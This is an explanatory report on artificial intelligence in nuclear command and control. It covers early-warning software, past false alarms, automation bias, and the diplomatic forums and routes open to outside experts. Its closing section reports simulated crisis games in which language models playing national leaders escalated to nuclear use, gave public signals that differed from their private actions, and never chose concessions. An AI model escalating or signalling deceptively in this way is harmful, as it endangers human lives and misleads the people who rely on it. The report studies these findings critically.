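# Independent Experts in Nuclear Arms Control Talks on Artificial Intelligence

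## Where could AI enter nuclear decision-making, and why ask outsiders about it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Nuclear-armed states are modernising these systems and considering where they might use artificial intelligence (AI) in them. Their governments have begun to discuss the dangers, and several have stated that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is an open question what part technical experts who are outside government and represent no state could play in those discussions.

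The public knows more about the American nuclear command system than about any other country's. It consists of more than 250 separate programmes, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, on a workshop of 30 officials, academics and analysts. The programmes serve five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, managing forces and directing forces. Specialists call the requirement for the whole system "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president gives a valid order and must never work otherwise.

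"AI" covers several kinds of software that might go into such a system. Rule-based software follows if/then instructions written by programmers. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) points out that NC3 has contained some since the Cold War. In machine learning, programmers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit them. No one writes the resulting rules, and no one can fully read those of a large model. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems that learn from text and produce text. Saltini wants a firm line between the older and newer techniques because they carry different risks. Rule-based programs work well on inputs their designers foresaw and badly on others, while modern models can handle a much wider range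 but may give wrong answers with high confidence.

### One alert, from sensor to order

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take much less. Infrared satellites detect the exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. Conventional software turns the signals into a track and raises an alarm when the track meets fixed criteria. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data.

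Machine learning could enter at this first step. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also mentions comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for patterns that suggest a faulty instrument. All such classifiers are limited by the examples available for training. No state has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack on itself, so the software has to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations.

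Duty officers then have to assess whether the track is an attack. In the United States, they look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight that triggers a false alarm in the satellite will not trigger one in the radar. If each sensor gave a false alarm on one occasion in a thousand (an invented figure) and the causes were independent, both would do so together on one occasion in a million. But if a single program processed both data streams, and on one occasion in ten thousand it failed in a way that corrupted both, false double alarms would come about a hundred times as often, and better sensors would not prevent these failures.

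Much of the development work on AI for early warning aims to merge data from different sources. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States already uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data from several command centres. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was asking companies for more ambitious software, Military Times reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software would merge video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data's arrival. The request concerns missile defence and threats in space, and it is still far from a working system. But American warning satellites serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, and the specification allows for fully automated workflows as well as ones that include an analyst.

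If the assessment holds up, officers brief the head of state. A US president can then choose among plans that the military has prepared in advance. Older software helped with that preparation, including missile targeting and logistical planning for launch orders, according to Saltini. A language model could summarise the incoming reports for the briefing or propose and compare responses. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered planning, targeting and decision support (software that interprets information or proposes options for the people who decide) among the riskier uses of AI. They could not tell whether the United States was considering generative AI, which includes language models, for any of these uses. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the American nuclear forces. He expects AI to improve key decisions without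 replacing the humans who make them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

The Federation of American Scientists cites analysts who favour delegating some nuclear decisions to automated systems, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for transmitting a launch order if its leaders were dead. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, is therefore a little too reassuring when it finds no serious proposal to entrust the decision to launch to a computer.

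The order finally travels down a human chain of command to the launch crews. Conventional software encrypts and authenticates the message. AI might help verify identities and signals, or keep forces operating when an enemy has cut their communications.

Some contractors want AI to enter the decision chain earlier, before any missile has been launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it flies, and in AI that predicts when a launch is coming. The magazine reports that one product of the firm Rhombus made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 of them right, or 78%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about, because predicting that nothing will happen is often correct. A false prediction of a launch could be worse than a false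 alarm about one already under way, because the response might be an attack on the other side's launchers. The magazine is sharply critical of these efforts, and it infers from contracts and commanders' remarks that such tools are coming to the nuclear arsenal.

### How much of this is in service

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. He is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Yet in the same year, the Federation of American Scientists described AI as already present in early warning and signals processing. The two accounts probably conflict mostly because they define AI differently. The federation's clearest example is rule-based software, while Shanahan seems to mean newer kinds of AI. *Artificial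 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that the public does not know which countries use AI for which purposes.

The limited evidence for 2026 suggests slow movement. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts to apply AI to the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. Workshop participants with government experience told the Federation of American Scientists that one reason for the slow pace is that much of the equipment is too old to run AI. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force wants an AI interface to its Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems. This use is well away from the alert chain. All of this evidence is American, and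 the other nuclear states disclose less.

### What a human decision leaves open

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow showed the launch of an American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he did not know this. He later said that he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, that he distrusted the satellite system because it had only recently entered service, and that ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

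Petrov doubted the alarm partly because radar had not confirmed it. This was an example of dual phenomenology, though the radars would have needed more minutes to detect a real attack. His other reasons, an expectation about how the adversary would behave and a suspicion about the machine, came from outside the sensor data. A program that combines sensor readings includes neither unless someone has built them in. It is uncertain how close the world came to war that night, because other officers stood between Petrov and a launch order and might also have doubted the alarm.

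In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, and the screens showed a large attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains just what the sensors would report in one. But that depends on where the false data enter the system. American officers cleared up the alarm within minutes by checking the sensors' raw data, which showed no missiles. Software with access to the same data might have caught the mismatch, but only if someone had thought of that comparison beforehand.

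People and machines were both in the chain on those nights, and a promise of human control allows many arrangements of the two. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical one in which software does everything from reading the satellites to giving the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human still decides, so the arrangement satisfies the promise, but that person has no other information to go on. People also tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists points to a considerable literature in which people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. People also make the opposite error, and an officer who has learned to ignore the software may ignore a correct warning.

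"The loop" certainly includes the order to launch, but it is unsettled whether it also includes the assessment of early-warning data. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, takes the narrow view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He argues that AI belongs throughout NC3, including early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop likewise counted rule-based AI in early warning among the low-stakes uses. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 both began in early warning, which casts doubt on these views.

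Advocates hope that faster processing by AI will give a leader more time to think. The workshop participants worried that it could leave less, because quick analyses invite quick decisions and speed up the conflict. Correll warned in August 2026 that an adversary's AI could also accelerate targeting and shorten the time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. The risk depends heavily on a state's weapons. A state that fears losing its silo-based missiles may plan to launch them on warning, before the attack lands, which makes an erroneous alert far more dangerous there than in a state whose forces can wait.

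Shanahan is most concerned about AI influencing nuclear decisions without anyone noticing. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to prepare an assessment of troop movements, which then feeds into a broader assessment that reaches the people drawing up nuclear options. AI would have influenced those options without entering NC3, and the leader wouldn't know it was involved. Shanahan would at least require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

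### Who knows what

Judging these risks takes two kinds of knowledge that few people have together. Officials know the secret systems and the doctrine, such as which second sensor would confirm an alert, how long the duty officer has, and what the leader gets to see. AI researchers know how the models fail. Performance can drop when conditions differ from those in training, an attacker can corrupt the training data, and input changes too small for a person to notice can flip the result. The Federation of American Scientists describes both communities as small, with arcane knowledge that takes time to acquire.

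Evaluating software that distinguishes missiles from false tracks requires more than one kind of knowledge. A machine-learning researcher would ask which launches were in the training data, and how the software performs on a type of missile that was not. Only an official can say whether an adversary is about to field such a missile, and what happens in the warning centre when the software is wrong.

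Governments came to the subject late. McGuire recalls proposing at the White House in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, and Defense Department colleagues wondering why anyone would do such a thing. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, says in the same conversation that most nuclear policy people could not see what AI changed. By 2025 the participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop still knew of no process or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. They thought much of the conceptual work could be done without classified information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the remaining task as turning a broad political principle into "operational safeguards". Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies, with support from experts in technology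 companies and universities.

STRATCOM has begun to involve outsiders in a limited way. It is inviting businesses and academic institutions into an NC3 Innovation Alliance through research agreements, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, discussed its findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners at the command's symposium in the summer of 2026. Both efforts help one government with its own technology, which is different from advising talks between several governments.

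There is a reasonable case that states need no outside help. The nuclear powers run large weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Sandia in the United States and Aldermaston in Britain. Their scientists hold security clearances, can recruit machine-learning specialists, and can test the real system, whereas outsiders can only test their best guess at it. Saltini, an outside expert herself, admits that secrecy allows only an approximate understanding of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Sharing secrets with outsiders also increases the number of people who could leak them. And some experts already work both inside and outside the laboratories, such as Vaddi, who is now at both Sandia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

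This argument is strong for a state checking its own equipment, though Shanahan, who had inside access, still asks for company and university experts. It is weaker for talks between rivals, because a Chinese delegation has little reason to trust an American weapons laboratory's account of how a model fails, and vice versa. The most capable models also come mostly from private companies, whose staff have seen them fail in ways that a weapons laboratory may not have. But outsiders still couldn't check what a rival has installed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers limits on AI in nuclear command impossible to verify, even with intrusive inspections, because a state could easily disguise what its code is for.

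How an outsider might contribute depends on the kind of meeting. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, which an outsider normally joins only at a government's invitation, for instance as an adviser to a delegation. Track 1.5 talks mix outsiders with officials who attend informally and do not commit their governments. Track 2 talks are among people outside government, such as academics, retired officers and company researchers. Shanahan wants candid discussion of AI and nuclear weapons on all three tracks. The participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop suggested track 2 in particular, as a way to educate experts and broaden China's thinking about risk, though Chinese experts might describe that purpose differently.

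## Which government talks cover the subject today, and how do outsiders reach them?

Governments discuss AI and nuclear weapons in several forums, none devoted solely to the subject. Outsiders usually find it easiest to enter the forums with the least influence over nuclear-armed states. An accredited researcher can address delegates at the United Nations in New York, but most of them represent countries without nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states can disregard the majority. When the nuclear powers meet among themselves, they decide who else may attend and usually admit no one else.

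### The P5 Process

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5 because they also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Since 2009 their officials have met regularly to discuss nuclear matters in the P5 Process, under a chair that rotates each year. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but do not take part.

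Some P5 meetings are for senior officials and others are at "expert level". These experts are government employees, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, who specialise in subjects such as nuclear doctrine. The United States convened an expert-level meeting on doctrine and risk reduction in Cairo in June 2023. An earlier working group led by China compiled a glossary of nuclear terms, which the five states published in 2015.

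Three of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT have taken a joint position on AI. In a working paper for the 2022 NPT conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. China and Russia did not join them. The promise is broad because "informing" seems to cover the people and programs that assess a warning as well as the leader who acts on it.

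All five nuclear-weapon states in the P5 have shown some interest in using it for nuclear talks. Russia has argued that the five should discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves before the General Assembly takes it up. In February 2026 a senior US official called the P5 the next logical step for arms control in general, though only one possibility among several, according to an AFP report on Space War. Britain and France have been reluctant to join arms control talks anywhere else, mainly because their arsenals are small, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). China rejects three-way talks with Washington and Moscow on cutting arsenals, but has proposed that all five promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

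American and Chinese officials held most of their working-level nuclear discussions in 2026 on the sidelines of P5 gatherings, according to sources in CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The evidence that the five discussed AI is weaker. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026) says the Arms Control Association reported that they were consulting in private on strategic stability and AI risks. This second-hand summary on a Russian news site gives no dates, participants or results.

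Outsiders cannot apply to attend the P5 Process. It has no secretariat or accreditation procedure, so any invitation comes from the chair, with the agreement of the other four states. The conferences in Beijing in 2019 and London in 2020 included sessions with academics and other outsiders. These sessions let a researcher put a point to all five delegations at once, but officials draft and bargain elsewhere. A specialist who wants to influence that work would probably do better to brief one of the five foreign ministries beforehand, or to meet the same officials at the unofficial expert meetings that some of them attend.

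### The NPT review

Almost every country belongs to the NPT. Its parties normally hold a review conference every five years, after a series of preparatory meetings. They adopt the final document by consensus, so a single government can block it.

AI entered this process as one of several "emerging technologies". Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) write in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* that the draft final document of the 2022 conference called for more regular dialogue on how such technologies affect nuclear risks. Russia blocked that document over Ukraine. At the 2025 preparatory meeting, Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command risked "catastrophic escalation", and Brazil said that it made nuclear use more likely. Schiff and Ashtakala, who work at an American think tank, think the debate focuses too much on danger. They wanted the 2026 conference to hold a technical dialogue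 on AI in verification, where inspectors already use machine learning to sort large amounts of data. Engineers could have contributed without access to any state's nuclear secrets, although the dialogue would have done little to clarify the risks in NC3.

The most direct request for outside expertise came from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons that proposes steps towards disarmament. In April 2025 fourteen of its members, including Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan, Sweden and Switzerland, submitted a working paper, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control*. They wrote that NPT members need to understand emerging technologies better, and that this requires "better integration of the expertise of actors from the civil and private sectors".

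But that sentence appears in the paper's account of the risks. In their recommendations for the review conference, the fourteen do not say who would choose the experts, where they would sit or whom they would advise. They do encourage the nuclear-weapon states to use the P5 Process to reach a common understanding of how new technologies could affect their NC3 systems, and they ask all parties to report regularly on what they are doing about the risks. The recommendation that matters most in practice for specialists is that each nuclear-weapon state conduct an independent "fail-safe review" of the safety, security and reliability of its weapons and related systems, if it has not already done so. A government could appoint outsiders to such a review, and keep the findings secret, without any other state's consent.

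The review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a consensus document, the third failure in a row, so the parties adopted nothing on AI and gave experts no mandate. Russia alone had blocked agreement in 2022, but this time several countries were prepared to do so and the P5 were divided among themselves, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The war in Iran was one cause, and Chatham House also blames the P5 for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. In November the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

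The NPT meetings are fairly accessible. Non-governmental organisations can apply for accreditation, follow the open meetings, organise side events and speak in a session reserved for them. Governments submit the official working papers, so a researcher who wants a proposal on the record has to persuade a delegation to adopt it. Governments can also appoint outsiders to their delegations as advisers, which lets them into closed meetings, but as part of a national team.

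Delegates also hear from specialists before a conference starts. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a series of briefings ahead of the 2026 conference, and Switzerland, one of the fourteen Stockholm states, sponsored the series. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) describes the briefing on AI, a 90-minute online session on 10 February with a researcher from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States, an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Alice Saltini, the researcher on AI in nuclear decision-making. The James Martin Center also reaches delegates through the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of reference documents that includes the main paragraphs of the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command.

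A briefing like this may be the only technical advice that a small delegation without its own AI specialists gets. A nuclear-armed state has laboratories to consult, and a webinar is unlikely to change its position.

### The General Assembly and resolution 80/23

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament, and all 193 UN members belong to the Assembly. In October 2025, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico put forward a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the UN library's entry for the draft (United Nations, 2025). Mexico proposed the text in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a non-governmental newsletter on the debates. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of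 AI in nuclear command.

The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states took four steps:

- They demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated.
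- They urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, to rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to tell "relevant forums", voluntarily, how they are doing it.
- They stressed the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums.
- They put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

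None of this creates an expert body, commissions a study or gives scientists a role. If a nuclear-armed state did publish a policy, diplomats would have to judge on their own whether it amounted to control.

A technical adviser might have improved the resolution's preamble, which lists "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design" among the limitations of AI that could lead to hallucinations (confident but false outputs). Automation bias occurs in the person reading the output, so better training data would not fix it. The error does not affect the resolution's demands, but a government relying on the preamble might clean its data to try to fix a problem of staffing and staff training.

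None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports the reasons several of them gave. Russia considered a debate in the Assembly premature. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond NC3 and did not account for differences between nuclear-armed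 states in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose about them.

The Western objection is accurate but incomplete. The preamble mentions AI's benefits for verifying disarmament, but not for catching a false alarm. Still, France and Britain voted against a resolution whose preamble quotes their own commitment to human control. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

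The Stockholm Initiative's members also split over the resolution. Kazakhstan sponsored it and Argentina voted against it, eight months after both had signed the paper asking for more outside expertise. Japan, which also signed the paper, abstained in the First Committee, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, Transcend's repost of a report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK.

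RSIS sees the resolution as a platform on which norms could gradually develop. That may be too hopeful while none of the states that own the relevant systems vote for it, although the agenda item did prompt one of them, India, to explain its position. On 19 October 2026 an Indian representative told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times (2026). The article covers the debate but does not mention a new draft resolution, so it does not show whether the committee later voted on one or whether such a draft provided for experts.

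Accredited organisations can follow the First Committee's open meetings and speak in a session set aside for civil society. They have more influence earlier, while a resolution's sponsors are still drafting it. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 are mostly small and medium-sized states with far fewer technical staff than the nuclear powers, and they could have shown the preamble to a machine-learning researcher without anyone's permission.

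Some of the same governments meet under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which had 74 parties in October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. Outsiders can reach the diplomats involved comparatively easily. At the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum, held before the treaty's first review conference, a Mexican disarmament adviser spoke on a panel about the risks of AI in nuclear weapon systems (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

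### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is important mainly because China joined it. According to ECFR, US and Chinese delegations met for talks on nuclear arms in November 2023 but reportedly made little progress, and China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

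Biden and Xi promised less in 2024 than the three Western powers had in 2022, and the General Assembly later called for something different from both. Suppose a program merges satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and alerts an officer, who briefs the president. The 2024 statement allows this as long as the president decides. The 2022 wording also requires a human to take part in informing that decision. It is unclear whether an officer who only reads out the program's conclusion meets that requirement. The General Assembly wants human control and oversight of the system itself, which suggests that someone must be able to question or override the program. None of the three texts defines its terms. A specialist could help the drafters by asking what the officer would need to see, and how much time they would need to check it, for their role to count as control.

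In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. If they chose to discuss nuclear weapons there, the 2024 statement would be a natural starting point because both governments have already accepted its language. These are track 1 talks, so outsiders need an invitation.

The two countries have also held informal, preliminary discussions about visiting each other's nuclear sites. Chinese officials raised the idea in 2026, according to a source cited by CNN, and the discussions covered the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Such visits could bring together weapons scientists from both countries, some of whom work on AI. Laboratory staff are not independent of their governments, but they could discuss how a model fails in more detail than most diplomats can.

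Chinese President Xi Jinping, US President Donald Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their joint declaration, published in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no such agreement. Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. There the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They mention neither AI nor experts.

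Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for the dialogue. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, and the Chinese foreign minister said that the three countries would continue to coordinate at the working level. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding and set no ambitious goals.

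If the dialogue happens, AI may not be the first topic. ECFR suggests starting with an agreement to notify each other before missile launches, and with a Chinese centre for urgent messages like those the United States and Russia already run around the clock. Neither measure requires disclosing software, but both would reduce one of the dangers of AI in early warning, because an officer who knows about a test in advance has a reason to doubt a program that classifies it as an attack.

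The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that progress requires sustained dialogue among diplomatic, political and military experts from all sides. A discussion of AI would also need machine-learning specialists. Outsiders currently have no formal way into the Shenzhen dialogue, so the people to approach are the working-level officials who would shape it.

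### Talks on military AI

Two other sets of meetings deal with military AI as a whole and touch on nuclear weapons. The UN track began in 2024, when the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The Secretary-General also invited written contributions from civil society, scientists and companies.

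In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, with Russia and the United States among the five opposed. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier but said the new one risked leading to centralised global control of a critical technology. Governments and non-governmental organisations met from 15 to 17 June 2026, in what Klare describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. These exchanges are among the more open official meetings for outsiders with something to contribute on AI in warning systems. They can produce shared vocabulary, and the UN's disarmament office writes a summary for the Assembly, but participants do not negotiate commitments.

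The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea held the second in 2024. The organisers invite company staff and academics as well as officials. According to the Arms Control Association, governments at the second summit endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the 2022 formula on human control of actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed it, but China, one of the countries whose agreement would matter most, did not. Governments were therefore able to adopt the more demanding wording at a forum that included industry.

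| Forum | Members | Status at the end of 2026 | Route for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 Process | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Active in 2026; content of any AI discussions not public | Invitation from the chair; briefing one of the five governments; unofficial meetings |
| NPT review | Almost all states; India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan take no part | Conference of May 2026 ended without consensus | Accreditation, statements and side events; UNIDIR briefings; a delegation that adopts a proposal or appoints an adviser |
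| UN General Assembly, First Committee | All 193 UN members | Resolution 80/23 adopted in December 2025; subject debated again in October 2026 | Civil society session; advice to the states that draft resolutions |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 74 parties in October 2025, none nuclear-armed | AI discussed at a forum before the first review conference | Panels alongside diplomats; advice to member governments |
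| US-China talks | China, United States | Human control affirmed in 2024; AI dialogue announced in September 2026 | Government invitation or a place on a delegation |
| Shenzhen dialogue | China, Russia, United States | Promised in November 2026 without a date; declaration does not mention AI | No formal route; contact with working-level officials |
| UN informal exchanges on military AI | Open to all UN members | First held in June 2026 | Attendance by non-governmental organisations |
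| REAIM summits | Governments that choose to attend | Blueprint with nuclear wording endorsed in 2024, without China | Invitation as a company or academic participant |

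## What can experts establish without seeing the classified systems?

Governments keep most details of their NC3 secret, so external experts who speak to negotiators have to argue from public evidence. That is enough for some questions. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same in every warning centre, and anyone can test a publicly sold language model. Other questions depend on facts that only a system's owner has, such as what software it runs and how often that software has been wrong. Public evidence can narrow a third group of questions but not settle them.

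| Question a negotiator might ask | What public evidence can do | What only access would add |
|---|---|---|
| How much more should a leader believe two alarms than one? | Answer it for any assumed error rates | The real error rates |
| Can a language model that seems cautious in one test turn aggressive in another? | Answer it for models on public sale | Whether a military version behaves the same way |
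| How often would officers accept a wrong alarm from a machine? | Narrow it with experiments, exercises and accident records | Tests with the actual officers and software |
| Which uses of AI in NC3 are the most dangerous? | Narrow it to a rough ranking | The back-ups around each system and the time allowed for a decision |
| Would AI make a leader more or less likely to use nuclear weapons? | List ways in which it could do either | The state's doctrine, plans and forces |
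| Do two warning channels share software or training data? | Explain why it matters | The answer |
| Has a state kept its promise of human control? | Define what to look for | The answer, if inspectors could get it at all |

Work on the fifth question shows how far general analysis can go. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky 2022), an unclassified study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, examines how AI and other new technologies could affect a leader during a conventional war that is turning nuclear. It distinguishes five decisions, from sending a nuclear signal to launching an all-out war, and for each considers six things that technology could change, such as the leader's grasp of the situation and control over the forces. All 30 cells of the resulting grid contain both a plus and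 a minus, because the effect could go either way.

Durkalec and his colleagues assume that nuclear states have enough in common to justify a generic discussion, while accepting that each has its own culture, politics and military circumstances. A delegation could use their grid as a checklist to remember, for example, that a tool that improves early warning might also shorten deliberation. But the delegation could not use it to determine which effect would be larger in Russia or in Pakistan.

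### Language models in simulated crises

In the experiments that have attracted the most press attention, language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. One of the five models generated the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world" for a move towards nuclear war. Saltini cites this as an example of software whose goals do not match human values.

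In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, who works at King's College London, wanted longer games in which the players could build up reputations. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, the fear of a first strike and the threatened fall of a regime. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline disclosed to the models.

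On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then produced a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them. Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation, with a small probability, replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. The opponent couldn't tell that the change was unintended.

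The press reported the result under headlines such as *AI models chose nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated war games* (2026). The 95% is the share of games, not of decisions or players, in which at least one of the two players used tactical nuclear weapons (20 of 21). Payne's percentages for the individual models imply that 32 of the 42 players, or 76%, used them. His results include a second 95% figure, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and demonstrations. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still very high level, and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war.

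These numbers would change with the rules and the prompts. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and the models then wrote at length about the uses of unpredictability. In one scenario, the instructions warned a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that instruction as a reason to press its advantage. Reasoning about such windows of opportunity appeared in every game of this type. Payne counts it as strong support for a theory about rising and declining powers, but it is at least as good evidence that language models follow their instructions. The games also had victory conditions, and every contest between rivals produced a winner. That may help explain why no player chose any of the eight available concessions, although Payne looks for the cause in the models' training or in their reasoning about reputation.

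The games had no human players, so they do not show whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. He adds that those models were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

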